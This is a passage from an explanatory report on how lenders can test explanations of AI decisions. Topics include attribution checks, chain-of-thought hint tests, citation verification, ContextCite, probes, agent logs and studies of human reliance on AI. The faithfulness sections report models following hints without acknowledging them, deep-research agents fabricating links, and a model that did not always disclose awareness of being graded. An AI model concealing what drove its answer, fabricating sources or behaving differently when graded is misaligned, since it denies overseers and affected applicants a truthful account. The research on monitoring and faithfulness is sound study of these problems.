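A lender can run fewer tests on a live decision, but those tests check the explanation that somebody will receive. Sampling error is the easiest to check, because the lender can calculate it from model calls it has already made. In the loan case, the effect of missed payments is larger than that of income by an average of 0.015, but the difference has a standard deviation of 0.039 across the possible orders. If a larger model showed the same pattern, 10 random orders would give a margin of error of about 0.024, which is too wide to rank the two reasons. A hundred orders would reduce it to about 0.008.

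The lender can also compare the sum of the attributions with the change in score. *GeoXplain* (2026), which explains weather forecasts on demand, uses this check. The check can reveal that integrated gradients used too few steps or that a trained explainer made an error. It can't reveal errors in permutation sampling or KernelSHAP, because both methods force the attributions to add up to the change in score.

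The lender can test LIME's formula on new cases similar to the applicant's. The equally weighted formula for the loan differs from the eight scores by about 0.011 on average and gives 0.2875 for the real application instead of 0.30. It is accurate enough to describe the general pattern, but not to distinguish two reasons whose effects differ by 0.01.

| Check on one decision | What a pass shows | What it can't show | Extra cost |
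|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | More sampling would probably change little | That the baseline or method is suitable | Almost none |
| Sum against score difference | The total is right | That each input has the right share | None if the lender has stored the baseline score |
| Local fit on 200 fresh cases | The formula matches the model on similar cases | How the model behaves elsewhere | 200 calls, or 0.4 s |
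| Repeating with a new random seed | The main reasons don't depend on one sample | That the reasons are correct | About twice the cost of the explanation |
| Deletion curve for 20 inputs | Resetting the top inputs has a large effect | The right order when effects overlap | Up to 19 calls, or 0.04 s |
| Agreement among 20 models | The decision doesn't depend on arbitrary design choices | That the decision is correct | 20 calls, or 0.04 s, after training the models |

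The times assume that each call takes 2 milliseconds. A system like the one Slack and colleagues built could pass any of these checks, so the lender also needs to control who can change the deployed program.

Repetition is the slowest check for sampled explanations. With 100 orders and 20 inputs, it adds 3.8 seconds, and the lender learns little from it beyond what the sampling error already shows. It is more useful for LIME or a counterfactual search, where a new seed can produce a quite different answer. If a check fails, the lender can draw more samples or switch to a slower method before sending the letter. If the lender has to report a tie, it can store the margin of error in the decision record.

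## What can a language model offer as evidence for its answer?

Suppose the lender gives its loan officers an assistant built on a large language model. The assistant reads a refused applicant's whole file and recommends whether to uphold the refusal. The file holds about 100 sentences of letters, bank statements and branch notes. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time.

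The methods that worked for three inputs are far too slow here. A table of every combination of 100 sentences would have about 10³⁰ rows, and each call may take seconds instead of 2 milliseconds. Even with sampling, SHAP took Rawal and colleagues 22 minutes to explain each prediction about a court appeal. Unlike the loan model, a language model can also write a fluent reason for its answer within seconds when someone asks for one. But that reason is another output of the model, and it may not match whatever produced the answer.

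Suppose a note in the file records the branch manager's opinion that the refusal should stand. The assistant recommends upholding the refusal and gives the three missed payments as the reason. The officer needs to know whether the manager's opinion influenced the recommendation.

### Written reasoning and the hint test

Many models now write a chain of thought (CoT), a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. These steps become part of the model's input, so they can affect the answer, unlike an explanation requested afterwards. They may still omit other factors that affected the answer.

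Researchers check for this with the hint test. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they look for the hint in its reasoning:

$$\text{faithfulness rate}=\frac{\text{switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switched answers}}$$

The best-known version is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), which added six types of hint to questions from two standard exams for AI models. The hints included a user's suggestion, an earlier answer supposedly from the model itself, an answer key in the question's metadata and leaked grading code. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training rewarded models for exploiting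 hints, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning for 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was an answer from "unauthorized access", 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion and 35.5% when it was their own supposed earlier answer. The branch manager's note most resembles the professor's opinion, so the assistant could easily follow it without mentioning it.

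These percentages depend heavily on who or what judges the reasoning. Young's second method of classifying the same answers gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, partly because Young's hints were more explicit. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* describes an experiment, run by Redwood Research's automated research software, that also failed to reproduce the original DeepSeek-R1 results. An older judge model gave a rate close to the original, while a newer judge rated the same reasoning as much more faithful. A lender can therefore compare models within one study, but none of these rates is a fixed property of a model.

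The Redwood experiment covered 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6. Anthropic had stopped relying on this test because its recent models seemed to have mostly stopped using hints, but every model in the experiment still followed some incorrect hints. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed them relatively often and rarely mentioned them. All 30 models were less faithful when the hint was correct than when it was incorrect, by a median of 34 percentage points. The gap fell to 19 points after the researchers removed questions that a model could answer correctly on another try.

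The officer may not see the full reasoning either. Using a rough keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show users only a summary of their newest models' reasoning, so the Redwood researchers had to judge those models by the summaries.

### When a model has to show its working

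Some influences are harder for a model to leave out of its written reasoning. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) compared plain hints with encoded ones. In one code, A stands for 0, B for 1 and so on, and the hint is the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. The sum is 23 + 3 = 26 and the remainder is 2, which stands for option C. Most models have to write out this calculation to follow the hint.

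Dhoot and colleagues measured how often a model followed a hint without acknowledging it, then subtracted how often it chose the same answer without a hint. For plain hints, the difference ranged from 0.03 to 0.38 across 11 models and was highest for GPT-5.5. For coded hints, it was close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many coded hints but acknowledged almost all of them. The experiment can't show whether the other models were unable to decode the hints or could decode them but were less likely to follow them.

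In the loan case, this suggests that the officer can trust reasoning that adds up twelve months of bank statements more than reasoning that weighs opinions. The manager's note is a plain sentence, and following it takes no calculation.

This protection could also shrink as models improve. Most models in the study needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 was almost as accurate without them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues found that models usually wrote out their working even when they didn't need to, but that habit could disappear with further training.

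### Unfaithful reasoning without hints

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tests models without artificial hints, using ordinary questions in reversed pairs, such as whether one place is south of another and, separately, whether the second is south of the first. A model that answers "no" to both has contradicted itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this with a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. It compared hemispheres to answer one question, but in the other it argued that "south of" means little for places so far apart.

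The study used 4,834 pairs of questions and ten answers to each question. It counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy differed greatly between the two questions and the errors matched a general bias towards "yes" or "no" on similar questions. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%, or two pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question might change which facts a model recalls, in which case the reasoning could be inconsistent but still faithful. However, they found signs of the bias inside the models before the reasoning began.

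The low rates for the better models are encouraging, but they don't contradict the hint test's results. A reversed pair reveals a problem only when the answers conflict, and the manager's note could push every answer about this applicant the same way. The lender can adapt both tests to its own assistant by swapping the order of two applicants in a comparison and by running the same file with and without the note.

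### Whether an omission makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A short text can't describe everything that happens in a large network, so it may accurately describe some influences and omit others. They applied two other tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test. They checked whether the answer changed when they replaced the reasoning with three dots, and when they trained the model to forget one step of it. For some models, more than half of this reasoning passed at least one of the two tests.

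They also sampled many answers to each question. If $n$ sampled answers follow the hint and $c$ of them mention it, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers mentions it is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For one small model and the professor's hint, this reached almost 90% with 16 answers. It hardly rose for hints in metadata or visual marks. But the formula makes a large rise easy to get. If only 4 of 32 answers mention the hint, a single answer has a 12.5% chance of mentioning it, but a set of 16 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

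Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. An engineer can learn a lot from an incomplete account, but the applicant receives only one letter rather than 16, and EU law entitles her to an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to her data. If the manager's opinion decided the matter, a letter that mentions only her missed payments fails that standard even if every sentence in it is true.

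### What reasoning costs

Young found that the median length of a model's reasoning ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, generating this reasoning would take 8 to 38 seconds. At an assumed €10 per million tokens, it would cost about €830 to €3,800 for 100,000 decisions. If the assistant needs to reason to get the answer right, the lender pays this anyway, and using the reasoning as evidence adds only the cost of storing and reading it.

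Longer reasoning is not always more faithful. The model with the longest reasoning in Young's test had a faithfulness rate of 56.9%, while GPT-OSS-120B reached 84.9% with a median of 951 tokens. Arcuschin and colleagues found slightly more unfaithful pairs when they raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, because the model then invented reasons for answers it had previously declined to give.

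### Citations and whether they support the claim

A citation is easier to check than a chain of thought, because the officer can open the source. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) divides the check into three parts: whether the link works, whether the page is about the right subject and whether it supports the claim. The paper tested 14 models that write research reports, and they did worst and differed most on the third part. As the models searched more, their citations supported their claims less often, although the links still worked and the pages still looked relevant. An officer who only glanced at the sources would therefore miss the unsupported claims.

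*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) measured the first part. It compared language models that search the web with "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report.

| System | Links per query | Fabricated links | All links that fail to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models with web search | 3.0 to 24.3 | 4.8% | 6.8% |
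| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 113.1 | 13.3% | not given separately |
| OpenAI deep research | 41.2 | 3.5% | 10.1% |

At these rates, a typical Gemini report would contain about 15 fabricated links and an OpenAI report one or two. Most of OpenAI's dead links led to pages that had once existed.

A citation can lead to a working source that doesn't support the claim. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) tested four search engines that write their own answers. It found that 74.5% of citations supported their sentence, and that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. Those systems are now old, so the study is a better guide to measuring support than to how a current product would score.

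A lender could have a second model check every citation, which would take about one call per claim, but the checker would also make mistakes. *GRACE* (2026) tested how well models find steps in a piece of reasoning that the supplied documents don't support. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged about 81 out of 100, GPT-5.4 about 79 and the small Qwen3-8B about 50. The loan assistant's citations are easier to check than a research agent's, because the loan assistant's sources are all in one file and the software can confirm that a quoted sentence appears there.

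Even a perfect citation shows only that a source supports the claim. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from showing that the source caused the model to make the claim. If the assistant followed the manager's opinion and then cited the credit agency's record of three missed payments, the citation would pass all three checks, but the officer would not learn from it that the manager's opinion had influenced the answer.

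### Tracing an answer to parts of the prompt

ContextCite looks for the cause by removing parts of the text. It works in four steps:

1. Split the file into sentences and keep the model's original answer.
2. Remove a random half of the sentences, on average, and calculate how likely the model would be to write the same answer from what remains.
3. Repeat this with other random selections, usually 32 to 256 times.
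4. Fit a formula that gives each sentence a weight, and use the weights as attributions.

If $v$ records which sentences remain and $f(v)$ is the probability of the original answer, the formula is

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i.$$

Most statements depend on only a few sentences, and the fitting method, LASSO, uses this by pushing most of the weights to zero. That is why 32 selections can be enough for a file of 98 sentences, as in one of the paper's examples. For each selection, the model processes the existing answer in a single pass, which is much faster than writing a new one, and the same passes can serve for every sentence of the answer.

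Cohen-Wang and colleagues test fidelity by removing the highest-ranked sentences, much as in a deletion test, and measuring how far the log-probability of the answer falls. Suppose the assistant's recommendation has a probability of 0.90 with the whole file and 0.20 without the manager's note. The fall is ln 0.90 − ln 0.20 = 1.50, so the note mattered a great deal. They also test whether the weights correctly rank the effects of removing random groups of sentences. With only 32 selections, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative in the comparison on two small models. It also ranked malicious instructions hidden in a document as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

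Giving each sentence a separate weight can mislead when one sentence's effect depends on another, as it can with loan data. If two letters mention the same missed payments, ContextCite would divide the effect between them, because about a quarter of its selections leave out both. These weights can't show that either letter alone would have been enough.

*SPEX* (2025) looks for such combinations directly. In a text of 128 sentences, it picked out the group of three that people had marked as important from 341,376 possible groups. However, it needs tens of thousands of model calls. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) needs a tenth as many because it uses the observation that when a group of inputs matters together, smaller groups within it usually matter too. It fits decision trees to the model's responses and reads the important groups from the trees. It reproduced the model's outputs about 20% more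 faithfully than methods that score each input separately.

Attention weights, which also gave the mobile network its fastest explanation, take much less computation to use. A large language model has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests on two models, averaging the weights over all heads worked almost as well as ContextCite on one model and poorly on the other. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces AT2, which instead learns how much to count each head by training on the effects of removing sources. AT2 performs about as well as methods that need far more computation. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) found a single head in one model that points clearly to the words an answer came from, though other heads were less precise.

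The next table assumes that the assistant reads the file and an existing answer in 0.2 seconds and makes its passes one after another.

| Method | Passes for 100 sentences | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one suspected sentence | 1 | 0.2 s |
| AT2, after training | 1 | 0.2 s |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | 6 to 51 s |
| Remove each sentence in turn | 100 | 20 s |
| ProxySPEX | 2,000 | about 7 minutes |
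| SPEX | 20,000 | about 67 minutes |

If the officer already suspects the manager's note, the method in the top row is the obvious choice. ContextCite is more useful when nobody knows what to suspect. With either method, the lender should measure the probability of the recommendation, not of the whole letter, or the results will partly reflect the assistant's choice of words. The lender also needs a model that reports the probability of a given text, which many online services don't provide.

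### Probes and attribution graphs

A model's activations are the numbers it calculates between the input and the output. A probe is a small classifier that uses some of these numbers to estimate whether a certain property is present, such as an invented fact or a harmful request. The simplest probes are logistic regressions.

Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model has already calculated. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found that reading the activations added no measurable delay for one request, where the model's own pass took about 26 ms, and added 0.067% for eight requests at once. Those figures exclude the probe's own calculation, which is small. By contrast, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes Google's work on probes that detect misuse of Gemini in production, estimates that monitoring every conversation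 with an equally capable language model could double the cost. The main weakness of the probes was that those trained on short texts failed on long ones, which would be a problem for a lender with long files.

A lender must also choose the score that triggers an alarm. If a probe raises no false alarms on $m$ harmless examples, the lender can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below $1-0.05^{1/m}$. This limit is 4.2% with 69 examples but 12.2% with 23, so *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* set no threshold for a task with only 23. On another task, a threshold meant to keep the false-alarm rate below 10% produced a rate of 18.7% on new data, so the lender would need to keep checking the rate after release.

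A probe may add little to simpler signals. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that the model's confidence in its own output detected errors at least as well as a probe in every model above 410 million parameters. Unlike output confidence, a probe can raise a warning before the model writes anything. The study also tried to correct errors by altering the activations the probe had identified, but this failed in all seven models.

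That failure illustrates why a probe is weak evidence of a reason. A probe can show that the activations contain information about the manager's opinion, which is expected if the assistant has read the note, but not that the recommendation depended on that information. Testing that requires changing the information and seeing whether the recommendation changes too.

Attribution graphs are meant to show directly what an answer depended on. Researchers replace parts of the network with a substitute whose units tend to stand for recognisable concepts, then trace how those units influenced one another and the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic estimated at the time that a person needed a few hours to understand a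 graph, even for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours each, the lender's 1,000 requests a year would take 3,000 hours of expert work, and most would yield no clear explanation.

Developers do use evidence from inside their models before release. In its 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used such analyses to conclude that the model represents some of its destructive actions as transgressive while carrying them out. Anthropic also found that the model doesn't always write it down when it is aware of being graded. This evidence shows how a model tends to behave, but a loan officer couldn't use it to explain a particular decision.

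### What an agent's log can prove

An agent is a language model that works in many steps and uses tools to do things like search files or send messages. The assistant would be an agent if it could request records from the credit agency, open the branch notes and draft the letter. Even if the stated reason for each step had a 95% chance of being complete, independently of the other steps, a 20-step task would have only a 36% chance of having complete reasons for every step.

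Agents also seem less likely to acknowledge what they learn through tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to them. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. When the answer followed the preference, every model recorded this decision less often if the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Such a decision was also harder to find when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history instead of a summary. An instruction to name relevant sources narrowed the gap between messages and tools in only seven models.

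The manager's note would normally reach an agent this way, as raw text from a tool. The lender therefore has a strong reason to log what the agent did, in addition to what it wrote about its reasons. The software that runs the tools, not the model, should write this log, and it should record each request, the data returned, the time of each step and the model that produced it.

Such a log can disprove a stated reason without any model calls. If the assistant wrote in its letter that it had confirmed the missed payments with the credit agency, and the log contains no request to the agency, the claim is false. A log can also show what the answer omits. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Anthropic's apps passed some flagged requests from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding tool Claude Code, only a separate log entry recorded the switch,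 so people testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

But the log can't prove that the agent used everything it opened. An entry recording that it read the manager's note at 10:02 shows only that the note could have influenced the recommendation. To find out whether it did, the lender can remove the note from the stored data and rerun the later steps. The lender should do several runs with the note and several without it, because an agent may choose different steps on each run even when nothing has changed.

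Storing the log is cheap, since an agent that reads 5,000 tokens in each of 50 steps produces about 1 MB of text, but a person would need around 12 hours to read those 250,000 tokens. OpenAI has automated part of this work for GPT-6 Astra. It monitors every use of the released model that involves tools for signs of misbehavior, and describes the computing cost as significant. The lender could limit its own costs by automatically comparing each factual claim in a letter with the log, and by rerunning the agent without a suspect document only when an applicant contests the decision.

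## Do explanations help people decide better?

A loan officer can receive a perfectly faithful explanation of why a system refused a loan and still be wrong about whether to uphold the refusal. In many experiments, people who saw an explanation followed the system's recommendation more often, whether it was right or wrong, and were no more accurate than people who saw the recommendation alone. In most of the exceptions, the explanation made the answer much easier to check.

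### What counts as a better decision

| Measure | What researchers record | Example from the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Joint accuracy | How often the person is right with the system's help, compared with each alone | Officers' decisions on reviewed refusals |
| Reliance | How often the person follows right advice and wrong advice | How often officers uphold sound and unsound refusals |
| Predicting the model | How often the person correctly guesses its output for a new case | Whether the applicant can tell if a higher income would be enough |
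| Time | Time to read the explanation and decide | Minutes per review |
| Success in contesting | How many wrong decisions people challenge and get reversed | Refusals that the lender withdraws after a complaint |

Reported trust and satisfaction are separate, because both can rise while decisions stay the same.

Joint accuracy depends on both kinds of reliance. If the system is right in a share $a$ of cases, and the person follows a share $p$ of its right advice and replaces a share $q$ of its wrong advice with the correct answer, then

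$$\text{joint accuracy}=a\,p+(1-a)\,q.$$

Suppose the loan model is right 80% of the time. An officer who follows 90% of its right advice and corrects 30% of its wrong advice is right in 78% of cases. Now suppose an explanation makes the officer more trusting, so that they follow 95% of the right advice and correct only 15% of the wrong advice. The officer's accuracy rises to 79%, even though they catch half as many of the model's mistakes, but it is still lower than the 80% the lender would get by using the model alone.

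Judging when reliance is appropriate is harder. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) notes that two identical loan applications can receive the same advice even though one borrower repays and the other defaults. If only the outcome counts, an officer who follows advice to approve both has relied on the system appropriately once and inappropriately once, despite doing the same thing each time. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the officer went with the judgement more likely to be right, their own or the model's, given what the officer knew at the time.

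### Experiments up to 2024

Early studies often reported that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI 74.6%. An explanation could have raised accuracy there just by persuading people to agree with the AI more often.

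Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Some people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short argument. About 100 people completed each version of the task.

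On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. When people saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, they reached 89%, better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. Adding highlighted words as an explanation gave 88%, which was not significantly different, and explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

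The participants' opinions suggested a different conclusion. On the beer reviews, 70% found the AI's help useful when it came with explanations written by a person, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence. A lender that only surveyed its officers might pay for explanations that did not improve their decisions.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects in standard deviations, where 1 would be a very large effect. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

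People and AI together did well when people alone were better than the AI. In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone scored 81% on the birds and reached 90% with the AI. On the hotel reviews they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so there are probably now more tasks where, as with the hotel reviews, the AI alone is better than people alone.

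Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to these results. This is weaker evidence than Bansal and colleagues' experiment, because the analysis mostly compares different studies with different tasks, and explanations may help on some tasks and hurt on others. Still, the finding makes a large general benefit from explanations unlikely.

### When the model is biased

People often defend explanations as a safeguard against a faulty model. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial of this idea in the medical journal JAMA, led by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan. In it, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed the cause of patients' breathing failure from real case descriptions. The clinicians worked in 13 US states and each saw six AI predictions, according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the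 diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). Half also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the AI had used.

Without help, the clinicians' accuracy was about 73%. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The researchers also deliberately trained some models to be biased, for instance to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding heatmaps did not restore it, even when the heatmaps highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

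The heatmap contained a clue that the model was wrong, but to use it a clinician had to work out what the highlighted area represented, realise that it had nothing to do with pneumonia and then disregard the prediction. Similarly, if a loan model relied on postcodes as a substitute for ethnicity, seeing "postcode" at the top of a list of attributions would help a loan officer only if they knew why that was suspicious.

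### Whether the person can check the answer

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) found in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations reduce overreliance, the acceptance of wrong advice, under some conditions. Across five studies, 731 people tried to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path to it highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

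In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference. In the largest, which measured 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. Solving a maze that size takes much longer than following a line to see whether it crosses a wall. Written directions such as "left, up, right" gave the same information but were tedious to follow, and people who got them accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version.

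Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In their maze task, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If a fifth of the AI's answers are wrong, a perfect check is worth 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower. If only one answer in a hundred is wrong, the check is worth half a cent even at the higher rate, so people may check less as models improve.

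Fok and Weld generalise this into a theory. They argue that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They sorted 29 earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed this:

| Explanation allowed checking? | Experiments | Did people with the AI beat both people and the AI alone? |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but they also did so without explanations |
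| Yes | 5 | Yes |

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves after the results were public, so the table illustrates their theory more than it tests it. One of the 21 experiments was about lending, and it used feature attributions, which describe how a model reached its answer. No such description can establish whether the applicant would repay, which is what the loan officer needs to know.

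The officer can still check part of the case. A call to the credit agency may confirm or disprove that the applicant missed three payments. An explanation that identifies the credit file entry and its date would make that check quicker. Such an explanation would help the officer catch wrong data, but not a wrong conclusion the model produces from correct data.

Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. A person may guess the answer to a puzzle and then construct a proof, which is useful even though it doesn't describe how they found the answer. This is a good argument in the case of the officer, whose task is to decide correctly, but it doesn't apply to the applicant, who has a right to a faithful account under European law.

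### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a list of attributions into a readable story. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which general users found such stories more convincing than the raw SHAP output in 93% of cases. The paper's own experiment tested whether the stories also improve decisions.

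In one study, 320 people used a short table of facts to predict whether a student had passed a course, or whether someone's income was above a certain level. Everyone also saw a prediction from GPT-4o. A quarter got no explanation, and the others read one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. About 30% of people did better than the AI when they saw only its prediction or a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% when they read a persuasive one, although this difference could be due to chance. The explanations came from GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Marusich and colleagues compared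 them with explanations from newer models and expect similar results, but they did not repeat the experiment with people.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a much larger benefit on LSAT questions. They divided 80 people into four groups and gave each person ten questions, chosen so that ChatGPT-5 answered exactly six correctly. The last column is calculated using the formula above with $a=0.6$.

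| What people saw with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People given ChatGPT-5's explanations followed more of the right answers and corrected more of the wrong ones. A useful explanation should do both, but the other experiments with written explanations did not find this. Each group had only 20 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The study had no LSAT group working without AI.

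The finding fits Fok and Weld's theory if we look at what the reader can check. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can follow the argument and may find any flaw. A student's result depends on many things that aren't in the table, so even a sensible argument can lead to the wrong prediction.

But Fok and Weld had classified Bansal and colleagues' LSAT explanations as impossible to verify, and Cohen and colleagues reused those explanations in their expert group. Whether people can check an answer therefore seems to depend on the explanation's wording as well as the task. Bansal and colleagues had limited the explanations to two sentences and argued for every wrong option in the same tone as for the right one, so readers probably had few clues that an argument was wrong.

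Cohen and colleagues also tested visual puzzles in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. In one study, 27 people were 37.0% accurate without help, 49.8% accurate after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% accurate after then seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, even though it did not improve their accuracy. In a separate comparison with 100 people, those who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of its wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Readers have to match each sentence of an explanation to a part of the picture, which may be as tedious as following written directions through a maze.

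The LSAT result also depends on the AI being wrong 40% of the time. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people still followed 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, they would score about 87%, well below the AI alone. People might learn to trust a better AI more. An operator should therefore test explanations at its system's actual error rate.

The test should also include enough cases of each outcome to show whether the explanations push people towards one answer. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asked people whether texts were written by a person or an AI. In a pilot, one method's explanations seemed to favour the answer "human", so the main experiment measured accuracy separately for the two kinds of text. A lender's explanations could similarly make loan officers better at upholding sound refusals but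 worse at reversing unsound ones.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that explanations with links to sources can reduce overreliance when people search for information, although few people open the links. A quotation beside each claim would let the loan officer check it without searching a file of 100 sentences.

### Time and attention

If each explanation takes an officer one minute to read, 1,000 reviews a year require almost 17 extra hours. If the explanations raise accuracy by one percentage point, the lender gets ten more correct decisions, or one for about every 1.7 hours of reading. If they have no effect on accuracy, the extra reading doesn't produce any more correct decisions.

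Experiments can easily understate how much time explanations add. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, explanations appeared word by word, and timing started only when the text was complete. Even so, people took much longer to answer after reading an extremely persuasive explanation. A fair comparison would start timing when the person opens the case.

Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make people think before they accept advice, for instance by making them wait for the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such designs made people rely less on wrong advice, but also less on right advice. People did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so satisfaction would again have been a poor measure of how well the designs worked.

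A lender could use a mild version by having the officer record a view of the file before seeing the score. Fok and Weld note that an explanation can anchor people who haven't yet formed a view. In Cohen and colleagues' first puzzle study, each extra point of initial confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, lowered the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. Recording a view first would therefore help most if the officer's confidence is justified, but it could make a stubborn officer harder to correct.

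A system can also show explanations only on request. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers from four countries. The researchers described a busy period in which an AI detects that two aircraft may come too close and proposes a solution, then asked the controllers whether they would want an explanation for each of 11 purposes.

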